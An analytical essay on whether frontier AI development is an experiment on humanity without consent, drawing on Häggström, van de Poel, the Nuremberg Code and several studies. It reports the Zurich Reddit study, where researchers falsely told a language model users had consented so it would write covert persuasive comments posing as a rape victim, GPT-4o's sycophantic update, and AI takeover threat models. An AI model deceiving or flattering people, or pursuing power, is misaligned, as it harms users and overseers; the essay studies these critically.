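# AI Development as an Experiment on Humanity Without Consent

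## The charge and the argument behind it

The claim that AI companies are experimenting on humanity without its consent is a moral criticism of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building and releasing them. A handful of companies do most of this work, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train models on very large amounts of text and other data, test them, and then offer them to the public as chatbots such as ChatGPT and increasingly as agents that carry out tasks on their own. The critics borrow their vocabulary from medical research, where a doctor must explain the risks of a new drug and get the patient's agreement before trying it. They say AI companies do something similar to everyone alive without explaining the risks or getting agreement first.

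### Who makes the charge

"We are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment," Yoshua Bengio told an audience at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. He said a dozen people were running it. Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. That small news site is the only source for his exact words, but the programme of Berlin Science Week, a science festival, lists him at a different event in the city that day. The remark also fits what he said elsewhere that autumn. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called recent cybersecurity incidents a preview of losing control of AI. A week later, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026),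 he asked for guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who doubts that humans could control a machine much smarter than themselves, had said something similar in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched. "They're running an experiment on 8 billion people," he says of the chatbot companies in the magazine article *DESPITE DOOMSDAY WARNINGS*, adding that he doesn't think anyone consented.

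Only Yampolskiy's statement is about consent, although the two sound alike. Bengio's complaint in Berlin, as Radar Digital reports it, was about oversight. Makers of aircraft, buildings and medicines have to convince independent evaluators that their products are safe, while AI companies do much of the evaluating themselves. He wanted independent checks and a coalition of countries to steer the technology, neither of which would require a company to ask anyone's permission.

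The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a looser version of the charge at Davos in 2026. According to the session summary in dig.watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, he said that "we" are conducting a massive historical experiment whose consequences may not show for decades or centuries. But if everyone is the experimenter, it is hard to see who should have asked whom for consent. The charge requires something like Bengio's dozen people experimenting on the rest of humanity.

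### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, makes the complaint about permission concrete. He asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, turns round and asks whether to try to jump the gap. A sane passenger would decline, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

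Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who at the time was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Altman also had to weigh a benefit against a possible disaster. GPT-5 would be a useful product for many millions of people, but it might be able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and perhaps kill them all. Häggström lists three differences from the taxi case. Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of disaster from GPT-5. The stakes are much larger on both sides, since GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, and a disaster could kill eight billion people rather than four. And the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked very few of the people concerned, or perhaps none. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

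The point about asking for consent is the most secure of these. The unknown probability of catastrophe might turn out to be far below 1%, which would make the bargain look quite different. Häggström replies that the burden is on developers to show, before release, that the risk is small. His point about the stakes holds only if the harm grows more than the benefit, since a larger benefit also counts in favour of release. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but this proves little, because even with a 1% risk there would be no catastrophe 99 times in 100.

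The taxi case also combines two reasons against jumping. The risk far outweighs the benefit, and the driver needs the passengers' permission. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. The jump may now be a reasonable risk, but it still seems that the driver ought to ask the others before risking their lives. If the risk were tiny, though, the driver presumably would not need to ask. Häggström says that he would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> probability of a fatal accident, far below the risk of crossing a street. So a duty to ask begins somewhere above zero risk, and a critic of the AI companies has to say roughly where.

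### Three complaints in one slogan

Someone who calls people guinea pigs is accusing those in charge of at least three things: putting people at risk, studying them, and not asking them first. Each can happen without the others. A factory that leaks a chemical into a river endangers the people downstream, but it isn't studying them unless somebody takes measurements. An online shop that shows half its customers a green button and half a blue one is studying them, but puts them at almost no risk. A city council that renames a street without asking the residents neither endangers nor studies them.

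The remedies differ as well. Better testing, or not releasing a model, reduces the risk. A company that stopped collecting data from its users would no longer be studying them, but it might endanger them just as much as before. Only asking people for their consent addresses the failure to ask. Bengio's proposals mostly address risk, as drug regulation does. A regulator can establish that a medicine is reasonably safe, but it does not consent on the patient's behalf. Yampolskiy also wanted a safety remedy, a moratorium until somebody worked out how to build advanced AI safely, if that is possible at all. It is a little odd that critics so often invoke consent in support of demands that asking people would not satisfy.

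### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Yampolskiy was talking about the chatbots of 2023, and the article attributes ordinary harms to them: confident errors, plagiarism, and lost work for writers and artists. Such harms already exist, and researchers can count them. Many fall on users, who could in principle stop using the product, but an illustrator can lose commissions to an image generator without ever having used one.

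"Eight billion people" better describes the catastrophic risk, which extends to people who have never used a computer. Häggström argues for this risk in two steps. The first, about capabilities, is that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, because evolution is unlikely to have left humans near the ceiling of intelligence and because thinking is a kind of information processing that does not require a brain. Such a machine may also come soon, though Häggström regards this as the part of the argument most open to reasonable debate. The second step, about motivation, is that the machine may come to pursue goals quite different from human values unless its builders manage to align it with them. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and staying switched on and gathering resources would help the machine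 achieve almost any of them. Häggström also cites laboratory findings, some of them Anthropic's own, of current models misbehaving despite their developers' efforts to stop it.

Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson gives his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately, because the probabilities accumulate. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%.

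LeCun, on the other side, has said that today's systems pose no catastrophic risk, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, a German collection of expert statements on whether AI research should slow down, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) describe the risks as real but hard to measure. That difficulty weakens any claim that the risk is large without showing that it is small, and it makes the word "experiment" seem rather more apt.

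The companies acknowledge the danger. Altman has described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". According to Häggström, OpenAI concluded in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that these risks needed more research. OpenAI released the model anyway. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a preliminary prospectus for its sale of shares. Radar Digital reports that in it the company acknowledges that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, that models may advance faster than people's ability to evaluate them, and that its own safety measures may not be enough.

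The risk warnings in the prospectus seem to reflect more than legal caution. American law requires companies to tell investors about significant risks, and lawyers tend to list remote ones as well, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of powerful models the month before, and the heads of other AI companies agreed with him. There are also technical grounds for worry. Häggström points out that no finite amount of testing can cover all the situations that will arise once the public has a model. People who dislike what they read in the prospectus can decline to buy the shares, but they will still be exposed to the risk.

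### The argument in numbered form

Put as an argument, the charge has three premises.

1. Developing and releasing frontier AI is an experiment on the people exposed to its risks.
2. Experiments on people are permissible only with their informed consent.
3. The people exposed to frontier AI have not given that consent.

So developing and releasing frontier AI, as the companies now do it, is impermissible.

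A defender can deny premise 1 by saying that the companies are selling a product, not running a study. A defender can deny premise 2 by saying that some experiments on people are permissible without everyone's consent, for instance when the risk is very small or an independent body has approved the work. A defender can deny premise 3 by saying that people have consented, either by using the products or through the governments they elect.

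The argument can also fail if "experiment" means different things in premises 1 and 2, even if each premise seems true on its own. In a broad sense, introducing a technology is an experiment whenever people can learn its effects only by introducing it, and premise 1 is fairly easy to accept in that sense. Premise 2 gets its plausibility from medicine, where the Nuremberg Code of 1947 made consent the first condition of research on people, and where philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant object to using a person merely as a means. In medicine, an experiment is a study designed to learn from the people in it. The critic therefore has to show either that frontier AI is an experiment in this narrower sense, or that the duty to get consent extends to experiments in the broad sense.

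The conclusion is that the practice is wrong because it lacks consent, however good the odds, so it would apply equally to a release that was nearly certain to benefit everyone. Häggström, though deeply alarmed himself, does not go that far. He at first finds it plausible that Altman would act wrongly by risking Häggström's life without his informed consent, but then decides that this medical idea is a poor fit for engineering projects that affect whole societies, and asks for democratic consent instead.

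### What consent requires, and from whom

Bioethicists commonly divide informed consent into five parts: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and an act of permission. In the taxi, disclosure means that the driver tells the passengers what he proposes and what could go wrong. They must also understand it; a tourist who nods at a question in a language she doesn't speak hasn't consented. Their choice is voluntary if nobody forces them or presses them so hard that they can't realistically refuse. It wouldn't be voluntary if the driver threatened to leave them on the motorway at night. Competence is the ability to make this kind of decision, which a small child lacks. Finally, they must say yes; a passenger who sleeps through the question hasn't given permission, even though he hasn't refused.

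Informed consent requires every part, so premise 3 is easier for the critic to defend than it might appear. Disclosure is difficult for frontier AI because nobody can give a figure for the risk like the taxi's 1%. Consent can still be valid without such a figure. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug accept risks that the doctors cannot quantify, and their consent is valid as long as the doctors admit this. Understanding may be harder to achieve, because winners of the same Turing Award disagree about whether there is a catastrophic risk.

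Another question is whose consent is needed. The medical rules mainly cover research subjects, the people a study intervenes on, or whose data it collects, in order to learn something. A bystander is exposed to the risks of a study or a technology without taking part in it or using it. If a hospital tests a live-virus vaccine, the volunteers are subjects, and a volunteer's flatmate, who might catch the virus, is a bystander. Someone whose chatbot conversations a company analyses to improve its next model looks much like a research subject. A farmer who has never been online is a bystander, since no company intervenes on her or collects her data, but a catastrophe would kill her too.

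Häggström's historical precedent has the same structure. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility and found it very unlikely, though in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. It was clearly an experiment, and as far as those in charge could tell, it put everybody alive at some small risk without asking them. But the physicists were studying a bomb, and nearly all of humanity were bystanders. If most of the eight billion people alive today are likewise bystanders to frontier AI, they are not "guinea pigs", and premise 2, which is about experiments on people, does not cover them without further argument. They may still have a grievance, like that of a passenger whose driver jumped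 the bridge without asking.

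## In what sense releasing AI is an experiment

According to Premise 1, developing and releasing frontier AI is an experiment on the people exposed to its risks. People use the word "experiment" in at least three senses, and the premise is much more plausible in some senses than in others.

In science, an experiment is usually a controlled study, in which researchers change one thing, called the intervention, and compare the result with what happens without the change. One example is a drug trial in which half the volunteers get a dummy pill. Philosophers of technology use the word more broadly, and speak of a social experiment when people can learn a technology's effects only by introducing it. A social experiment needs no hypothesis, and it can happen without anyone recording the results. In the loosest sense, an experiment is a gamble. Someone who puts their savings into a friend's restaurant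 may call it an experiment and mean only that it could go wrong.

If the critic uses "experiment" to mean a gamble, premise 1 is true, and the companies have more or less admitted it. But premise 2 then becomes absurd, because it would forbid anyone to impose any risk on others without their informed consent, even by driving to work. So the critic needs one of the stricter meanings.

### Controlled studies on people who weren't told

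Technology companies often run controlled studies. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares what they do. The online shop with the green and blue buttons was running one. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022) notes that platforms don't ask users to consent to these tests and rarely mention them, though the risk is usually minimal.

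In the most notorious of these experiments, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 to test whether emotions spread through text alone. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that the software hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

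The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, granted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research, but worried that it had not fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Whether or not the consent was adequate, this was an experiment on people by any definition. Its average effect was mild, although an average over hundreds of thousands of people can hide a few who were badly affected.

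The Zurich Reddit study was riskier for the people in it. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write replies there between November 2024 and March 2025, and found the AI three to six times more successful than humans at changing people's minds. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, their accounts posted 1,783 comments, and they measured success by counting the "deltas" that posters award to arguments that shift their view. The researchers falsely told the language model that the users had given informed consent, presumably because they worried that it would otherwise decline to write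 the comments.

Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they had checked every comment by hand for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

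An ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024, called it "exceptionally challenging", and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. It also said that the lead researcher had left in September, before the study began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. This is a little hard to reconcile with the university's first response. The forum's moderators reported that the faculty's ethics commission had formally warned the principal investigator, and that the university had declined to block publication on the grounds that the insights were important and the risks minimal.

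Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, disagreed about the risks. She told Horizons that an AI posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from being classed as low-risk, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life, though she admitted she might not have foreseen this if she had sat on the committee. In the end, Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews.

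OpenAI had meanwhile tested the persuasiveness of its own models on a downloaded copy of old discussions from the same forum, so nobody on the forum had to read a machine's argument. This method can't show whether a real poster would have changed their mind, but it does mean that researchers can study how AI affects people without experimenting on them.

So premise 1 is literally true of some of what goes on around AI. But these studies are a poor match for the charge, because they involved particular groups of internet users and, whatever their faults, nobody thought the studies might kill eight billion people.

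### Why tests anger people more than untested policies

The Zurich accounts lied to people about rape and race, so the anger may not have been about experimentation itself. Meyer, Heck and colleagues tried to isolate the objection to experimenting in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one of their scenarios, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters. Some participants read that he had a list of safety precautions printed on doctors' ID badges, others that he put the list on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to the badge or the poster to see which worked better. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, the badge scored 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

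Similar gaps appeared in most of their 16 studies, whose 5,873 participants included healthcare professionals. In a scenario about the design of self-driving cars, about 12% and 19% objected to the two policies, and 28% objected to a test comparing them. A scenario about basic income showed no clear difference.

The reasons participants gave were similar to the charge against the AI companies. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers coded, 18% of the people who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told those affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. Of the same group, 24% objected to experimenting itself, with phrases such as "playing with lives" or "guinea pigs", compared with only one of the 791 people who read about a policy. Yet patients under the policies were getting an equally untested treatment and had no more say in it.

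*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a more mundane explanation, that people object to an experiment because they object to one of the policies in it. Suppose a host serves each guest either a dairy dessert or a peanut one at random, and 30% of the guests can't eat dairy while another 30% can't eat peanuts. Each dessert alone is a problem for 30%, but the experiment is a problem for 60%, even if no one objects to experiments. The experiment should therefore be compared with each person's least favourite policy. Because Meyer and colleagues had shown each participant only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the rating of that policy by pairing up participants statistically. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment scored 3.48 and the worse policy 3.44. They considered the remaining two scenarios misleading for other reasons.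 In the hospital scenario, a director who has both badges and posters but gives each patient the benefit of only one seems to be withholding a cheap way to save lives.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment, so nothing had to be estimated. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below their own least favourite policy. The exception was self-driving cars, the scenario closest to AI. 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Opinion was also more divided than the averages suggest, since 44% ranked the experiment worst and 37% ranked it best.

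Mazar and others (2023) ran one direct replication and six with altered scenarios, and reported that experiment aversion did not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct replication had reproduced the effect, and that the other six had changed too many things at once to show which change mattered. The aversion is probably real in some settings, but it can easily disappear when the setting changes.

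If this effect is real, some of the indignation in "they are experimenting on us" may come from the word "experimenting". A company that gives everyone an untested product might attract fewer complaints than one that carefully tests it on half of them. But someone who reacts this way can become consistent either by dropping the objection to the test or by objecting to the untested product too. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before somebody imposes an untested policy, and critics of the AI companies can say that this is all they are asking for. Most people also found the options in these scenarios acceptable, and the critics deny that this is true of frontier AI.

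### How technology came to count as a social experiment

The idea that a new technology is an experiment on society is older than chatbots. About a century ago, American thinkers commonly held that experiments also happen outside laboratories, and the philosopher John Dewey described new government policies as a kind of experiment. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger applied the idea to technology in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They argued that engineering is a form of social experimentation because engineers can't fully predict what their products will do in use. Like AI's critics now, they called for consent, and they proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable.

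Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer reached a similar view from sociology in a 1994 article on society as a laboratory. They wrote of "real-world experiments" and focused mainly on risks that nobody can predict until a technology is in use. In 2007 a group of experts advising the European Commission, including Ulrike Felt, wrote that "we are in an unavoidably experimental state" and that public debate usually leaves this out. The group saw serious ethical and social issues if citizens were routinely becoming experimental subjects without any negotiation and without anyone calling it an experiment. Yampolskiy made a similar complaint sixteen years later.

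van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, tells this history and adds a criterion. A technology is experimental, he proposes, if there is so little operating experience with it that people can't readily judge its benefits and risks from experience. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental, but Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) uses the iPhone as its example. Regulators would have insisted on years of trials before letting anyone sell a revolutionary cancer drug, but Apple needed nothing of the kind to launch a device that changed how people spend their days.

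How much experience it takes for a technology to stop being experimental depends on the effect in question. Van de Poel points out that after more than fifty years, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste safely for up to 10,000 years still is. The same is probably true of chatbots. After four years of ChatGPT, teachers know a fair amount about machine-written homework, but nobody has experience operating an AI that is better than humans at gaining control of the world.

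### The control dilemma

The social effects of a new technology are hard to learn in advance, because most of them appear only once many people are using it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem in 1980, and it is now called the control dilemma. A new technology is easy to change because few people use it and little depends on it, but its effects are still uncertain. By the time they are visible, people have built businesses, laws and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

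Cars are a good example. According to an article in The Conversation, people used to walking in the street had to make way for cars in the early twentieth century, and cities rebuilt their roads to accommodate them. A city that dislikes the result today can't simply remove the cars.

One response is to try to predict a technology's effects better. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, partly because there will still be surprises and partly because people tend to focus on scenarios that are thrilling but very unlikely. His example is "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all matter on Earth. Even Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, conceded that it was improbable, and it drew attention away from more pressing questions about nanotechnology. Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. He follows the philosopher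 Karl Popper, who wanted reformers to try changes in a limited part of society first, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that planners with limited information can only "muddle through" by trial and error.

Catastrophic risk from AI currently seems harder to dismiss than grey goo, since Bengio stands by his warnings and Anthropic included the risk in its own prospectus. This risk is also a problem for the gradual approach, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. They can do that when a chatbot invents legal citations, but not when an AI takes control from humans, and a hundred small, well-monitored releases might teach them little about the one that goes wrong in that way.

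### A bridge, a car, a chatbot and a training run

Engineers have long experience with the design of van de Poel's bridge, so they aren't learning its effects by opening it to traffic. Opening it is a very small gamble, because it might still fall down, but it isn't an experiment in any of the stricter senses.

A self-driving car on a public road is a harder case. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running a driving system that was still under development, according to the federal accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had not programmed the system to recognise and react to jaywalkers, as Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents. The human operator behind the wheel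 had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

Uber was studying its car, and there was no comparison group of pedestrians, so the test wasn't a controlled study of Herzberg, the bystander the car killed. It does fit the definition of a social experiment, because nobody had much experience of how such cars behave among people who cross where they like.

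In *Experiments and Consent* (2019), Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, argues that it makes no moral difference whether Uber's testing on public roads was an experiment. He was replying to a reader who held that Uber had violated research ethics by testing there without informed consent. Kaufman says that the wrong in infamous past experiments, such as leaving people's syphilis untreated, was harming people, and that Uber's wrong was likewise putting a car on the road that was nowhere near ready. His rule is that if it is fine to do A and fine to do B, it is fine to run an experiment comparing them. That seems right for badges and posters, but it is less helpful for a technology whose safety is in doubt, because nobody can yet say whether doing A is fine. Kaufman can confidently call Uber's car unready partly because investigators examined it afterwards.

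A chatbot release resembles the car more than the bridge. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, nobody knew what millions of people would do with it. Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University, gives the examples of students cheating in exams and lawyers filing briefs with fabricated cases. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she traces the practice to the software industry's habit of "continual beta", in which companies release unfinished products and watch people use them. She calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation and wants regulators to widen their definition of experimentation to include it. Her description of what happens is fair, but widening a definition doesn't by itself show that the old duties apply to the new cases. Some of the uncertainty returns with each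 new model, since people can learn little about an agent that can spend its user's money from experience with a chatbot that answers questions.

A company that trains a model without releasing it has introduced nothing into society. The engineers don't know exactly what abilities the model will have, so they are experimenting in some sense, but on the model. People outside the company are at risk only if the model gets out, because somebody steals it or because it acts on systems beyond the company's control. They would then be bystanders, as nearly everyone was at the first nuclear test. Premise 1 covers both "developing and releasing" frontier AI, but only release is a social experiment on the public. Development is still a gamble with the public's safety, possibly a grave one, and a critic who objects to it needs an argument about imposing risk, whether or not they call it an experiment.

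### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI calls its way of releasing models "iterative deployment". It releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from one to make the next safer. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay from February 2023, Altman argued that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand what is coming and to write rules for it. He also argued that things that seem right in theory often turn out strangely in practice, so it is better to learn from weaker systems than to get a single chance with a very powerful one. Two months later, in *Our Approach to AI Safety*, the company added that no amount of laboratory testing would let it predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology.

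In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because it feared misuse. *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) explains why the company changed its approach. If powerful AI were going to arrive in one sudden jump, it would make sense to treat early systems with extreme caution as practice. OpenAI had come to expect a continuous series of improvements instead, in which case the best way to prepare for the next system is to learn from the current one.

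Here OpenAI comes very close to conceding premise 1, since it argues that it has to release models to learn their effects. It doesn't concede that users are research subjects in the medical sense, and it would say, with some justification, that it is doing what van de Poel recommends. It can also argue that a company that built ever stronger models in secret and then released one would be running a much bigger experiment. But that argument compares two ways of releasing powerful AI, and Yampolskiy's moratorium would rule out both.

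OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, is an example of this policy. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and angry impulses, and the company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* acknowledges that the automated tests had looked good and that users in a small A/B test had liked the model, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI's controlled study had missed a problem that the company then found through a social experiment, the public release. Defenders can point to how quickly OpenAI noticed and reversed the change, but critics can reply that it noticed because the flattery had already reached the public, some of whom may have acted on it.

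The episode was also easy to learn from because the effect appeared within days, people could recognise it, and OpenAI could switch the model off. A slow decline in people's ability to write or reason for themselves would take longer to appear, and people would not be able to recognise it. If an AI model caused a catastrophe, its developer might not be able to switch it off.

### An experiment without an experimenter

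A scientist may still object to calling the release of AI an experiment. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that introducing a new technology is not an experiment in the sense used in the natural or social sciences, because nobody is in the position of an experimenter. In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the system, decides how to set it up and under what conditions to study it, and can end the experiment. She doesn't control the outcome, because then there would be no point in running the experiment.

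Most technologies work only in combination with laws, organisations and people, and Kroes thinks that introducing them therefore does not fit the usual idea of an experiment. An electricity network needs billing systems and operators as well as cables. The operators act for their own reasons, and may go on strike or depart from a protocol they think is wrong. Other people rebuild parts of the system from within. If the designers also change the technology as they go along, it is no longer clear what anyone has learned or what the lesson applies to. AI since 2022 fits this description fairly well, since companies replace their models every few months while schools rewrite their exams and competitors release their own products. Kroes suggests that such cases may be better described as "design experiments", in which people repeatedly adjust something in a messy setting that nobody fully controls,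 although he doubts whether even these are really experiments.

The objection is strong against the claim that AI companies are conducting a controlled study of humanity, because no second humanity without chatbots exists to serve as the control group. The companies also aren't a single experimenter, and even Bengio's dozen people are competitors who don't coordinate what they try. But Harari's "we" includes too many people as experimenters. Taylor insists that people are not conducting this experiment, and that others are conducting it on them. A few companies do decide what to release and when, even if they can't control what follows. Their ability to stop it varies. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model because it ran on OpenAI's computers, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights, the files that anyone needs to run it, can't recall them. Kroes adds that stopping an experiment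 doesn't always restore the original state, and that an experimenter can lose control of an experiment entirely, as happened in the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster.

The lack of a proper design also doesn't seem to excuse the companies. Suppose a drug firm put a new compound into a city's water supply and kept no records. It could truthfully say it had no hypothesis and no control group, but nobody would regard that as a defence. Exposing people to risk in research is justified partly by the knowledge it produces, which is why the lists of ethical requirements for clinical trials that van de Poel discusses include scientific validity. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo about the Zurich study, "Bad science is bad ethics". Other things being equal, the less people learn from a trial, the harder it is to justify.

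*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) illustrates how much a comparison group can add. In this field experiment with 3,160 participants, some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while others used an unmodified one. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points. If a company had given everyone the covertly persuasive chatbot, nobody could have distinguished the one-point shift from ordinary changes in public opinion.

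Companies may also keep what they learn to themselves. When driverless taxis were new in San Francisco, they blocked fire engines and stopped in the middle of the road, sometimes in groups, and firefighters once had to smash a car's windscreen to make it stop. According to the article in The Conversation, the city learned about these incidents almost entirely from residents and online videos, because the companies had few obligations to report them. The companies were learning how to improve the cars' driving, but the people sharing the streets with them found out little about whether the cars were worth having.

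A release is still not a controlled study, but a defender gains little by proving this, because people are still exposed and the exposure has lost one of its usual justifications. We can therefore grant the critic premise 1 for releases, in the sense of a social experiment. But the critic can then no longer simply take premise 2 from medicine, where the demand for consent grew up around studies with an identifiable researcher and identifiable subjects. Kroes urges caution about transferring that demand to new technologies for this reason. Van de Poel calls new technologies experiments, but he too thinks informed consent fits them badly, and he proposes sixteen other conditions instead.

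## Consent rules for research on people, from the Nuremberg Code to AI testing

Premise 2 is that experiments on people are permissible only with their informed consent. Critics of the AI companies rarely argue for this premise, presumably because they think medicine already settled it. Medicine did settle much of it, but its rules allow some research without consent, and most of them don't bind AI companies.

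### The Nuremberg Code

In 1947 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg passed judgment on doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The judges listed ten conditions for experiments on people, and the list is now known as *The Nuremberg Code*.

The first point of the Nuremberg Code is that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, be free of force, deceit and pressure, and understand enough to make an informed decision. Beforehand, the researcher must explain the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods, any reasonably foreseeable hazards, and the possible effects on the subject's health. Everyone who starts, directs or works on the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent, which they can't delegate. By this standard, an AI company couldn't leave that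 check to the school or employer that gives people its chatbot.

Point 1 of the Nuremberg Code is about as strongly worded as critics could want. It has no exception for low-risk research, and because it requires legal capacity, it would seem to rule out research on small children even with their parents' permission. But the judges were responding to torture and murder, so their rule may not suit something like a consumer survey, and later codes relaxed it.

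The Code requires consent, but its other nine points also limit what researchers may do to people who have agreed. Point 5 forbids experiments where there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur. Under point 6, the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem the experiment is meant to solve. Releasing a sufficiently dangerous AI model would therefore violate the Code even if all eight billion people had consented.

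It is less clear that frontier AI currently violates point 5. Even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% has reason to believe that people *may* die, but not quite that they *will*. Less likely disasters come under point 7, which requires proper preparations and adequate facilities to protect subjects against "even remote possibilities of injury, disability, or death". A researcher who admitted, as Anthropic has, that their own safety measures may not be enough would find it harder to show that they had met this requirement.

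Point 5 also has an odd exception. The judges wrote that "perhaps" it need not apply "in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects". On a careless reading, this covers AI developers, who would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, just as the driver in Häggström's taxi would have been in the car too. But a doctor who joins his own experiment shows only that he believes in it. His participation doesn't make the other subjects any safer or mean that they have consented.

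Under point 9 of the Nuremberg Code, subjects may end the experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. Users can close ChatGPT, but they could not withdraw from a catastrophe caused by AI. Under point 10, the last, the scientist in charge must be ready to stop at any stage on finding probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill a subject. OpenAI roughly followed point 10 when it pulled an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users.

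### Helsinki and Belmont

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as guidance for physicians. Unlike the Nuremberg Code, the declaration allowed a guardian to consent for someone who legally could not.

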